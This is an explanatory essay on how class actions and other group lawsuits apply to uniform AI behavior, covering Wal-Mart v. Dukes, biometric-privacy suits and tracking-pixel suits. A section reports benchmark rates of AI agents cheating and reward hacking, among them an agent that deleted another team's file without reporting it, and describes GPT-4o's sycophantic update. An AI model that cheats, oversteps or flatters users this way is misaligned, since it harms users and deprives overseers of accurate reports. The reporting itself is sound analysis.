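# Class actions and other group lawsuits over uniform AI behavior

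## How group lawsuits work and why scattered human decisions defeat them

A class action is a lawsuit in which a few named people sue on behalf of a larger group with the same complaint. The result binds everyone in the group except members who are allowed to opt out and do so. Class actions are one form of aggregate litigation, which covers any procedure for handling many people's similar claims together. American workers, consumers and investors have long used these procedures against companies and have begun to use them over AI systems. Maatman and Riley's *DMCAR Trend #9*, a review from the law firm Duane Morris, reports that class actions aimed at AI grew in 2025, including in employment, copyright and securities fraud.

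Suppose a company has a thousand managers who decide promotions, many of them badly. One distrusts women, another favors people like himself, a third is careless, and a fourth is fair. A woman who proves that her own manager was biased has proved nothing about the other 999. Now suppose that one AI model scores a million candidates and something in it lowers women's scores. Evidence about how the model treats one woman is then, at least roughly, evidence about how it treats the rest. If courts accept this distinction, a company that replaces its managers with a model may also make it easier for people to sue it as a group. Whether that threat is large enough to constrain deployed AI systems depends on many procedural rules, most of which predate the technology.

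### Four ways to sue together

If a company overcharges a million customers by $40 each, hardly anyone will hire a lawyer to get $40 back, and the company keeps $40 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that a class action pools these small claims into a sum large enough that a lawyer will take the case for a share of the winnings. People who would otherwise get nothing may then get something, and companies have a reason to avoid wrongdoing. The briefing also warns that a company facing a million claims at once may settle a weak case rather than risk ruin, and that lawyers paid from settlements may care more about their fee than about what the class members receive.

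In a class action for money, members receive notice, and the judgment covers them unless they opt out. A collective action, which US employment law provides for wage claims and age discrimination claims, by contrast binds only workers who opt in. Workers who never hear of the case, or who fear their employer, stay out. The age claims in Mobley v. Workday, a suit over software that screens job applicants, take this form.

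A coordinated proceeding keeps every lawsuit separate but puts them all before one judge for the shared pretrial work. The main federal version is multidistrict litigation, which Congress created in 1968 for cases with a factual question in common. It now covers more than half of all pending federal civil cases, according to HSF Kramer's *New Mass Tort Procedural Rules Have Taken Effect* (2025), though the federal rules did not specifically address how to start one until December 2025. Injury suits tend to end up in these proceedings because each person keeps an individual claim for damages.

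Mass arbitration developed in response to arbitration clauses, the contract terms that send disputes to a private arbitrator and usually forbid class actions. A law firm follows the clause by filing hundreds or thousands of individual demands. The company must pay most of the filing fee for each one, perhaps a couple of thousand dollars, before any arbitrator has looked at the merits. The National Law Review's *2025 Mass Arbitration Year in Review* (2025) reports that the American Arbitration Association, one of the two main bodies that run such cases, received 92 mass arbitrations in 2024 containing about 280,000 claims. Of the cases that closed that year, 1% of the consumer ones and 2% of the employment ones ended in an award, while 59% and 77% settled. The law firm behind the review, which defends companies, sees this as a sign of extortion. The figures fit that reading, but they would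 look much the same if companies were settling valid claims.

Sameness matters most in a class action, because a judge must first find that the members' claims are similar enough for one trial to decide them all.

### The tests of Rule 23

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in federal courts. A suit can proceed on behalf of a group only if the judge certifies it, and the people who bring it must prove that it qualifies. The Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits and Classwide Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes the judge's review as a "rigorous analysis" that often includes a hearing on the evidence and may extend to the merits of the case. Trask, in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), calls certification the real battle because few class actions reach trial, so plaintiffs who win certification have effectively won the case. Trask defends companies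 in these cases and puts the point strongly, but most class actions do settle, and certification largely determines how much they settle for.

Every class must meet four requirements. Numerosity means that the group is too large for its members to join one suit by name; more than forty people is usually enough. Commonality means that the members share a question whose single answer helps to resolve every member's claim. Typicality means that the named plaintiffs' claims rest on the same facts and legal grounds as everyone else's. Adequacy means that those plaintiffs and their lawyers will protect the other members and have no conflict of interest with them. An employee who wants a promotion, for instance, may represent rejected applicants poorly, since hiring them would add rivals for the same promotion.

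The suit must then fit one of the types that Rule 23 allows, two of which matter here. If the group wants a court order that changes the company's conduct, it must show that the company acted on grounds that apply to the group as a whole. If it wants damages, it must normally pass two harder tests, predominance and superiority. Predominance requires the shared questions to outweigh the individual ones. In a suit over a drug, the patients share the question of whether the drug can cause strokes, but whether it caused a particular patient's stroke has to be decided for each patient, and thousands of such individual questions can outweigh the shared one. Superiority requires a class action to be a better way to settle the dispute than alternatives such as separate suits. The superiority test may change, since the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Civil Rules (2025) had it on the agenda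 in October 2025.

### Wal-Mart v. Dukes

Rule 23 requires "questions of law or fact common to the class". On a loose reading, almost any group has some, such as whether its members all worked for the same company. The Supreme Court rejected that reading on June 20, 2011, in the largest employment class action it had seen.

Wal-Mart had about 3,400 stores and more than a million employees, and it generally left pay and promotion to local managers, according to the law firm FordHarrison. Women filled 70% of the hourly jobs in its stores and 33% of the management posts. Seven women sued on behalf of every woman who had worked in one of its US stores since late December 1998, about 1.5 million people. Trask (2013) explains in *Reactions to Wal-Mart v. Dukes* that the company had an official policy against sex discrimination, so the plaintiffs could not point to a discriminatory rule. They argued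 instead that managers used their wide discretion within a corporate culture full of bias, and that men got more than their share of raises and promotions as a result. A California trial court certified the class, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above it, upheld the certification twice, with dissents both times.

The Supreme Court reversed. The vote on commonality was five to four, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority. The women were suing over "literally millions of employment decisions at once", as SCOTUSblog quotes the opinion, and the case lacked "some glue" to hold together the reasons for those decisions. The reasons mattered because liability under Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination, depends on why an employer made a particular decision. Each woman needed to know why she had lost out, and the majority saw no single answer for all of them.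 It considered leaving the choice to managers the opposite of a uniform practice, because some managers would use fair criteria, some would use criteria that happened to favor men, and some would discriminate on purpose. Plaintiff Magazine's *Wal-Mart* quotes the majority's reasoning that showing that one manager's use of discretion was invalid "will do nothing to demonstrate the invalidity of another's".

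The plaintiffs' evidence could not show that the decisions had a common cause. Their statistics showed regional and national gaps, but a few stores might account for a regional gap. They had statements from about 120 women, roughly one for every 12,500 class members. Their sociologist testified that Wal-Mart's culture left it vulnerable to bias, but could not say whether stereotypes had driven 0.5% or 95% of its employment decisions.

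Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the four dissenters on this point, saw an obvious shared question, which was whether Wal-Mart's pay and promotion policies gave rise to unlawful discrimination. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Rules Against Wal-Mart Employees Seeking Huge Class Action* quotes her as writing that discretion without formal standards "has long been known to have the potential to produce disparate effects". Her view has some force, because a company that decides to leave its managers unchecked has made one decision that affects every employee, and a drop from 70% to 33% calls for an explanation. But answering yes to her question would not establish which women had been harmed or by whom, and the majority wanted an answer that would resolve more of each claim.

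On the money all nine justices agreed. The plaintiffs had asked for back pay as part of a suit for a court order, which spared them the predominance test. The Court held that claims for individual sums generally belong in a damages class. It also rejected the Ninth Circuit's plan for working out the amount. Mondaq's *In Wal-Mart the Supreme Court Significantly Tightens the Requirements for Demonstrating Commonality* describes that plan: a court-appointed official would decide a random sample of claims, and the court would extrapolate from the results to the whole class. In symbols,

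total back pay = N × p × b,

where N is the number of class members, p the share of sampled claims that prove valid and b the average award for a valid one. With invented numbers, if 30% of the sample had good claims worth $5,000 on average, 1.5 million women would produce a bill of $2.25 billion. The total might even be about right. The trouble is that nobody would have examined the claims outside the sample, so Wal-Mart could never have shown that a given woman missed a promotion for a lawful reason. The Court called this "Trial by Formula", and Proskauer's *Supreme Court Tightens Class Action Rules* explains what it required in its place: further proceedings to determine what each person was owed, with the company free to raise its defenses.

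In Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo (2016), the Court still allowed representative statistical evidence where individual proof would be the same, according to The Federal Rule Book's *FRCP 23 Class Actions*. A sample can therefore serve as evidence for the whole group if each member could have relied on it when suing alone. That condition is hard to meet for decisions by thousands of managers and looks easier to meet for the outputs of one model, though the people affected may still differ in ways that matter.

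Suits over human discretion continued after Wal-Mart v. Dukes, but they became smaller. The women who had sued Wal-Mart started again with single-state classes, as Trask recounts, and the Ninth Circuit sent a similar class against Costco back to the trial court for a closer look at commonality. Lower courts disagreed about how much Dukes had changed. By September 2012, 180 decisions had followed it and 105 had distinguished it.

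### The exception for a biased test

*Dukes* left open one route, which came from a much smaller case. Mariano Falcon, a Mexican-American employee of a Texas telephone company, applied to become a field inspector in 1972, but the company chose white colleagues with less seniority. He sued for himself and for other Mexican-Americans, including applicants the company had never hired. In *General Telephone Company of the Southwest v. Falcon* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the trial court should not have certified that class without a closer look. The justices saw a "wide gap" between one man's lost promotion and a company-wide wrong. The trial supported their view, because Falcon tried to prove his own claim by showing intent and the group's claim with hiring statistics, much as if they were separate cases.

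In a footnote, however, the Court said that if the company had used a biased testing procedure on both applicants and employees, a class of everyone whom the test might have prejudiced "clearly would satisfy" commonality and typicality. A class could also rely on significant proof that an employer operated under a general policy of discrimination. As the law firm Littler explains, the Court kept both routes in Dukes but found that the Wal-Mart plaintiffs could use neither. Wal-Mart gave its managers no common test that the plaintiffs could challenge.

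Some years after *Dukes*, Walmart agreed to pay $20 million and stop using a pre-employment test to settle a companywide suit over sex discrimination in hiring. ICAAD's *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* quotes the announcement from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII. The contrast with *Dukes*, which involved no such test, is suggestive but weak evidence about class actions. The agency can sue for a group without meeting Rule 23, and a settlement leaves the legal question undecided.

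An AI system that screens people is much more like the test than like the managers. Candidates who sit a test get different scores, but the questions and the scoring key are the same for all of them. A screening model likewise gives different outputs for different people while its internal numbers, instructions and settings stay fixed. A court can therefore ask whether the procedure marks down older applicants, or women, more than the job can justify, and get a single answer without examining each manager's reasons. Commonality requires only that the question have one answer, even if that answer favors the company and the whole class loses. The footnote has limited authority because it described a hypothetical test at a single employer, and courts need not extend it to a product that many employers buy and set up in their own ways.

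Even a perfect match would establish only commonality and typicality. Suppose 10,000 people apply for 100 jobs and the model that ranks them is biased against applicants over forty. The bias is an important question common to the class. But at most 100 applicants could have been hired under any ranking, so most of the rejected applicants lost no job because of it. To award lost pay, a court would have to determine who was qualified, who would have been hired under a fair ranking, and what each of them earned elsewhere. Federal courts also cannot award damages to class members who suffered no concrete injury. A judge could therefore accept that the model behaved uniformly and still find that the individual questions predominate.

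A class that asks only for a change in conduct avoids much of this. In Dukes, the Supreme Court reserved that kind of class for cases in which a "single, indivisible remedy would provide relief to each class member" (quoted by Proskauer), and an order to fix or withdraw one model comes close to that. Such classes have had some recent success against uniform government policies. The Congressional Research Service notes several broad injunctions since June 2025, when the Court limited the orders that judges could issue without a class. An order to fix or withdraw a model would protect future applicants but pay nothing to those the model had already turned away, who would still have to decide whether their own claims were worth hiring a lawyer.

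## How uniform an AI system's behavior really is

Comparing an AI model to a biased test assumes that the model treats everyone alike, which can mean three things. People may deal with the same mechanism, which includes the model's weights (the numbers it acquires in training), system prompt (standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation) and safety settings. They may face the same tendency, meaning that the system misbehaves at the same rate for each of them. Or they may receive the same output. If a thousand people each roll the same loaded die, they share a mechanism and a raised chance of a six, but most of them may still roll something else.

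AI users who sue as a group can usually show that the same mechanism affected them all, but much less often that they all received the same output. In a group lawsuit, uniform behavior therefore means conduct that comes from the same model, instructions and settings for everyone affected, even if individual outputs differ. A company opposing the class will look for differences in the model, instructions or settings and will usually find some.

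### Differences behind one product name

A product can keep its name while the model behind it changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in the year after its launch in May 2024. Each involved new post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds to people. OpenAI also tests candidate versions on a small number of users before a release, so two people who ask the same question on the same day may get answers from different models. A class of everyone who used GPT-4o in that year would cover the original model and its updated versions. The class's lawyers would have to show that every version had the fault, or limit the class to the dates when one version was in service.

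Business customers also make an AI system's behavior vary. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) distinguishes the developer, who sets the training objective and selects the data, from the deployer, often another company, which writes the system prompt and chooses the safeguards, the audience and the use. Two deployers can get quite different behavior from identical weights. Their settings matter little if training left a bias that no customer can switch off. But if each employer picks its own cut-off score, and only some cut-offs exclude older applicants, the case starts to resemble the one about Wal-Mart's managers. That is why the settings Workday's customers choose matter in the suit against Workday.

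Memory and personalization change what goes into the model. ChatGPT can store facts from a person's earlier conversations and use them in later ones, and users can write custom instructions. In April 2025 OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised a choice of default personalities, because one default could not suit the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. A company could argue that after months of personalization no two users have the same product. The plaintiffs could answer that the memory feature itself is the same for everyone, much as an exam that chooses each question based on the previous answer is still one exam. The plaintiffs seem right that the mechanism is uniform, but the company has a point that the tendency to misbehave may not be, since a model with a long record of someone's grievances may well misbehave more often for that person.

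Language models also involve chance. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a question gets a careful answer 96% of the time and a reckless one 4% of the time. Everyone who asks it faces the same risk, but only about one in 25 gets the reckless answer. Random sampling thus makes the answers vary without changing the mechanism or the tendency. A conventional scoring model doesn't sample, so it gives the same résumé the same score every time. In this respect, hiring tools are easier to treat as uniform than chatbots, unless a language model does the scoring.

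### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it was geared toward pleasing users even when that was bad for them. OpenAI admitted that besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

The sycophancy came from training. Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and makes the high-scoring kind more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had held sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the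 small group of users who tried the update liked it, and the company released it. These facts would be the same in every user's lawsuit, whereas the women who sued Wal-Mart had no comparable set of shared facts.

By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the update was a mistake. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took around 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old model back before paying users did. Within a week, people had used the old model, the updated model, and the updated model with a corrective prompt. A defendant could present these as three different mechanisms. But it is easy to tell which one a person used, because that depends on the date and the type of account, which the company can look up.

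The quick withdrawal also matters for remedies, because one technical change altered the product for everyone within about a day. An order to a thousand managers to stop favoring men would not change all their decisions that quickly.

The update's effects on people were much less uniform. Someone who wanted a spreadsheet formula that weekend may have noticed nothing, while ChatGPT may have told someone in a mental health crisis that a dangerous plan was a good one. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which Hilbert calculates is 630,000 people at 900 million weekly users. The figure describes the users' condition, not ChatGPT's effect on them, but it suggests how differently the same change can affect people. The injury suits over GPT-4o accordingly keep each person's claim separate.

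### Misbehavior as a rate

In April 2025 OpenAI's release process did not measure how often the model gave sycophantic answers. Outsiders now publish such measurements for several kinds of misbehavior. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) cheat to complete ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent was told to free up space in a shared store. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

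| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost eighty times the lowest. Since the models faced the same scenarios, a gap that large must come mainly from the models, so an expert witness could measure a tendency to cheat and attribute it to a particular model. The tendency depends more on the version than on the company, as Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8% and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% in Opus 5 to 4.1% in Opus 5.5. But the measurements are rough. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so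 an expert who told a jury "about 4%" would have to concede that the true rate might be less than a third of that or nearly double.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found something similar in July 2026, when all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined attempted to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the results as lower bounds because an automated monitor labeled the runs and may have missed some cheating. The figures are not comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks differ. AISI thinks that cheating depends heavily on the training techniques, which the developer chooses, and this may matter more to a lawsuit than the figures.

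A measured tendency still does not say how many people it affected. Suppose that an agent misbehaves in 4% of tasks, that each task is independent of the others, and that every instance does some harm. If r is the rate and n the number of tasks that a person gives the agent, then

chance of at least one harm = 1 − (1 − r)^n.

If each task has a 4% chance of causing harm, a customer who gives the agent 20 tasks has a 1 − 0.96^20, or about 56%, chance of being harmed at least once. Out of a million such customers, about 558,000 are harmed at least once, some 190,000 of them more than once, and 442,000 are never harmed. All the class members used an agent with the same fault, but only some were injured. At 100 tasks the chance rises to about 98%, so a class limited to heavy users would contain few unharmed members.

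The assumption of independence matters a lot here. At a 4% rate, a million customers with 20 tasks each would encounter 800,000 instances of misbehavior. If no customer encountered more than one, 80% of them would be harmed. If all the misbehavior fell on customers whose every task triggered it, only 4% would be. Gray Swan's averages are consistent with such clustering, since an agent that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the other 24 would also score 4%. A class of everyone who had used that agent would consist mostly of people it had not harmed, but if the class included only those who had used it for the one bad kind of task, almost all of them would have been harmed.

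Direct evidence shows that agents' tasks are not always independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, some of which could see their teammates' work. When the shared record was empty and the agents knew that work would count if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Two businesses running the same model could therefore have very different cheating rates simply because one lets its agents read each other's work. An expert applying a published rate to a class would need to show that the test conditions resembled those of the class members.

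### Similar answers and shared mistakes

Chatbots' answers to the same request vary less than one would expect from random sampling. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots and had each model answer each one 50 times, with the sampling set to allow a good deal of variety. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close the lists were, on a scale where 1 means practically the same. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request exceeded 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

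Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and a style. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even answers with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs pass 0.8. The original pairs pass 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers to the same requests, and people also often compare time to a river. But on creative tasks, Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that models' answers resembled each other much more than people's answers did, as Kim, Garg and colleagues report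 in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025).

For a lawsuit, counting how many answers share the same content is more useful than scoring their similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. If a false claim about a drug's dose had appeared as often, about four in five people who asked would have read it, and the rest would have had no complaint about that claim. The share also depends on how the request is worded. When the researchers asked for something less predictable, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. Since the members of a class seldom type the same words, their answers will probably differ more than those in the experiments, although Jiang and colleagues did find identical phrases in answers to paraphrased requests.

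Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a second test, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and found that the models' errors were strongly correlated when they compared a sample of the ratings with their own. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, though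 some of the answers may have leaked into the training data.

Concern about such agreement goes back to work on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kim and colleagues trace this concern to Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), a theoretical paper on how a shared algorithm can leave employers as a group with weaker hires. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues studied the people subject to these decisions, asking whether systems with shared components produce the same outcomes for the same individuals, which they call outcome homogenization. They also examined the share of applicants whom every employer rejects.

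Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to simulate what share of applicants would get no interview from any employer. In the simulation, each employer interviews its top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, an applicant's chance of missing every interview would be 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. When each employer used a language model picked at random, around 20% of applicants got no interview. If all 20 used the same model, they would pick the same quarter, and 75% would get none. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable. A shared model also had a benefit in a second simulation, where each employer could hire only one person. Applicants who got jobs ended up, on average, with employers they liked better.

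Correlation across companies helps a class less than it might seem. An applicant whom 20 employers reject through five different models has a grievance against the whole market, but no single mechanism to challenge and no single company to sue. The correlation may even help a defendant, who can argue that any other model would have rejected the applicant too. Applicants are in a much better position when all 20 employers buy their screening from one vendor, because a single company built the mechanism.

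### Which kind of sameness a court needs

A shared mechanism is enough for commonality if the claim challenges that mechanism. For example, whether OpenAI should have tested its April update for sycophancy has the same answer for every user, whatever the model wrote to each of them. The plaintiffs must then limit the class to people who used a version with the fault, and exclude customers whose settings removed it.

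A court needs evidence of how a system behaves across many cases to decide whether it treats older applicants worse or fails often enough to count as defective. The rejection rates of 10,000 older and 10,000 younger applicants with similar qualifications may be strong evidence of how a screening model treats age, whereas a single rejected applicant over forty is weak evidence. A judge who is considering ordering a change needs the rate for the version now in use, because an order to fix Opus 5 would not help customers who have since moved to Opus 5.5.

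Claims that depend on particular words, such as a false statement about a refund, require that class members received nearly the same output. Plaintiffs could ask the model the same question several hundred times and count how often the false statement appears. That would work only if the company had kept the version that class members used and they had asked roughly the same question.

Showing that customers were exposed to the same mechanism, and how often it causes harm, does not establish which customers were harmed. Plaintiffs in civil cases generally have to show that their claim is more likely true than not. If each task independently has a 4% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm first passes 50% at the seventeenth task, so on statistics alone a customer would need at least 17 tasks to win. Courts are unlikely to accept that cutoff when the company's logs might record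 what the agent did for each customer.

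## Choosing a legal claim that uniform behavior can prove

People who cannot easily show which of them an AI system harmed may still win as a group if they choose a claim that depends little on harm. To win any legal claim, the person suing has to prove a set of facts, which lawyers call elements. Suppose a company's health chatbot recorded conversations without permission, the company advertised it as checked by doctors, and it occasionally gave dangerous advice. The chatbot recorded every user in the same way. Every user could have seen the same advertisement, though some never read it. The dangerous advice reached only a few users, and whether it hurt them depends on what they did with it and how ill they already were. The chatbot's uniformity would therefore prove nearly all of a claim about the recording, much of a claim about the advertisement, and little of a claim about an injury.

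| Claim | What plaintiffs must prove | Common elements | Individual elements | How courts have ruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric privacy (Illinois) | The company collected a fingerprint, faceprint or voiceprint without written consent | How the scanning works; how the company asks for consent | Whether it scanned this person; whether this person signed a form | Classes certified against Apple, Amazon and employers |
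| Website tracking | Software intercepted private communications without consent | The code and its default settings | What data each visit sent; which privacy notice the visitor saw | Split: class status granted over health data, refused over tax data and in several other cases |
| Deceptive advertising | A misleading statement that would matter to buyers | The wording; whether it was false | Who saw it; for some claims, who relied on it | Classes certified for California Tesla buyers |
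| Insurance decisions | The insurer broke its policy or the law in refusing or delaying a claim | The algorithm; the policy's wording | What the human reviewer did; whether the insurer owed the money anyway | Suits against UnitedHealth, Cigna and State Farm partly survived early challenges |
| Personalized pricing | An unlawful pricing practice cost the buyer money | The pricing model | Each price; whether it exceeded a lawful one | Few rulings so far |
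| Personal injury | A defect or carelessness caused an injury | The defect; what the company knew | Cause, injury and loss | Usually separate claims |

### Biometric privacy

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 gives a group of plaintiffs a nearly ideal claim. Under the Act, a company may not collect someone's fingerprint, faceprint or voiceprint without notice and written consent. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that a person can sue over a violation without showing any further harm. Damages are fixed at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, unless the actual loss was greater. The plaintiffs therefore don't need an expert to tell the jury what a faceprint is worth or to trace what happened to it.

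The first of these cases to reach a jury concerned truck drivers who had to scan their fingerprints to enter rail yards belonging to BNSF, a freight railroad. In October 2022 the jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, one for each driver, and the judge awarded $5,000 for each, a total of $228 million. The judge later threw out the award because damages under the Act are discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75 million, or roughly $1,600 a driver before legal fees. Although the scanners were not advanced AI, the case shows how little a group must prove about its individual members under a law like this.

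The drivers' award could have been much larger. In 2023, in a case against the hamburger chain White Castle, the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arises with every scan. If N is the number of people, s the number of times the company scanned each of them and d the fixed sum, then on the plaintiffs' reading

maximum damages = N × s × d.

White Castle estimated its exposure at more than $17 billion. The court suggested that the legislature look at the problem, and in August 2024 Illinois amended the Act so that a person whom a company scans repeatedly by the same method can recover at most once, which in effect sets s to 1. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the amendment to pending cases. In *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, Chief Judge Brennan (2026) gave the example of a truck driver who said that the railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times.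 The amendment reduced his potential claim from $7.5 million, at $5,000 a scan, to $5,000 in total. Experts expect the ruling to lower settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

The number of people affected still matters, though, and a feature on a popular phone can affect millions. Apple's Photos app scans the faces in a user's pictures and groups the pictures by person. Young (2026) reports in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* that as many as 6.5 million people in Illinois could seek $5,000 each, for a total of $32.5 billion. Even at the rate for negligent violations, the total would be $6.5 billion. Both totals are maximums. Brennan repeats the Illinois court's view that a judge can set an amount that deters violations "without destroying defendant's business".

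Apple argued that the case needed individual proof. The app turns each face into a list of numbers, or faceprint, and Apple said that whether a faceprint counts as biometric information depends on each user's choices and how they label their albums. Apple also said it cannot see the faceprints or the labels. Its argument would be good if the law protected only faceprints with names attached. But if a faceprint alone is enough, the labels don't matter and the answer is the same for every user. A judge certified the class in June 2026, and a federal appeals court turned down Apple's appeal at the end of July. In October, another ruling largely rejected Apple's attempt to avoid a trial (Holland, 2026, *Apple can't escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans*).

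Amazon faces a similar class of Illinois residents for whom its Alexa assistant created a voiceprint on or after June 27, 2014. Levine's *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (2025) lists the case as unsettled in early October 2026, with mediation due at the end of that month. Consent can differ from person to person in these cases, but that need not prevent a court from certifying a class, and an employer can usually look up who signed a consent form. Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row* reports that a judge certified classes of workers against the trucking company Universal Intermodal even though some members might have signed consent forms.

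### Website tracking

The Meta Pixel is code that website owners install and that sends Meta data about what visitors do on the site. It raises the same difficulty as an AI model that one company builds and many others set up in their own ways. In 2026 two judges of the same federal court in California reached opposite conclusions about it.

The plaintiffs in the earlier case had used tax-filing websites such as H&R Block and TaxAct. They defined their classes by whose browsing data appeared in a Meta database called Hive. On March 30, 2026, Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to certify them as a class, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), the law firm that represented Meta. According to Baker Donelson's *CIPA Class Certification Denied*, the judge treated what data the Pixel had collected from each person as an individual question. One visitor might have sent Meta an income figure, and another little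 more than the fact that they had visited.

On October 30, 2026 another judge certified four classes of Facebook users who say that the Pixel collected their health information from the websites of hospitals and doctors. Richards (2026), in *A class action lawsuit alleging the Meta pixel illegally collected patient data*, sets out who belongs to each:

- people whose clicks on buttons for patient portals, appointments, bills or diagnoses reached Meta;
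- people whose messages identifying a doctor, condition or treatment reached Meta;
- people who communicated with a prescription drug's website and had a prescription for that drug;
- people whose devices received a Meta cookie or ran Meta's code while they were on a provider's site.

Three of these definitions depend on what Meta received or what a visit revealed, which may partly explain the difference from the tax case. Defining a class as people whose appointment clicks reached Meta already answers much of the individual question, provided that someone's records can identify those people.

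IBTimes UK's *Meta Accused of Tracking Patients' Medical Appointments, Prescriptions, and Health Conditions* (2026) reports that Meta's main reply was that healthcare providers control how they install and configure the Pixel. An AI developer could say the same about its business customers. But according to Richards, the plaintiffs allege that the Pixel's defaults sent patients' health information to Meta for most of the period, and that Meta never told providers to change them. If most customers keep a default, their freedom to change it produces little variety. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Calls Class Treatment in Health Data Pixel Suit Improper* (2026) reports that at a hearing in June, the plaintiffs' lawyer also argued that all class members had the same reasonable expectation of privacy, so nobody would have to ask each patient what they had expected. The judge rejected Meta's arguments against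 predominance, according to Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit*.

The judge limited part of a California claim to communications made from California or with a provider based there. The plaintiffs also had to redraw the device class to exclude two Meta tools that they agreed had never affected users' devices. Calculating damages may also be difficult. In June the judge had asked how to value health information, a question that Daily Journal's *Meta class bid turns on value of health data* (2026) suggested might decide the matter. The first three classes can also sue under wiretapping laws, which provide for fixed sums, but the device class cannot and will need another measure of loss.

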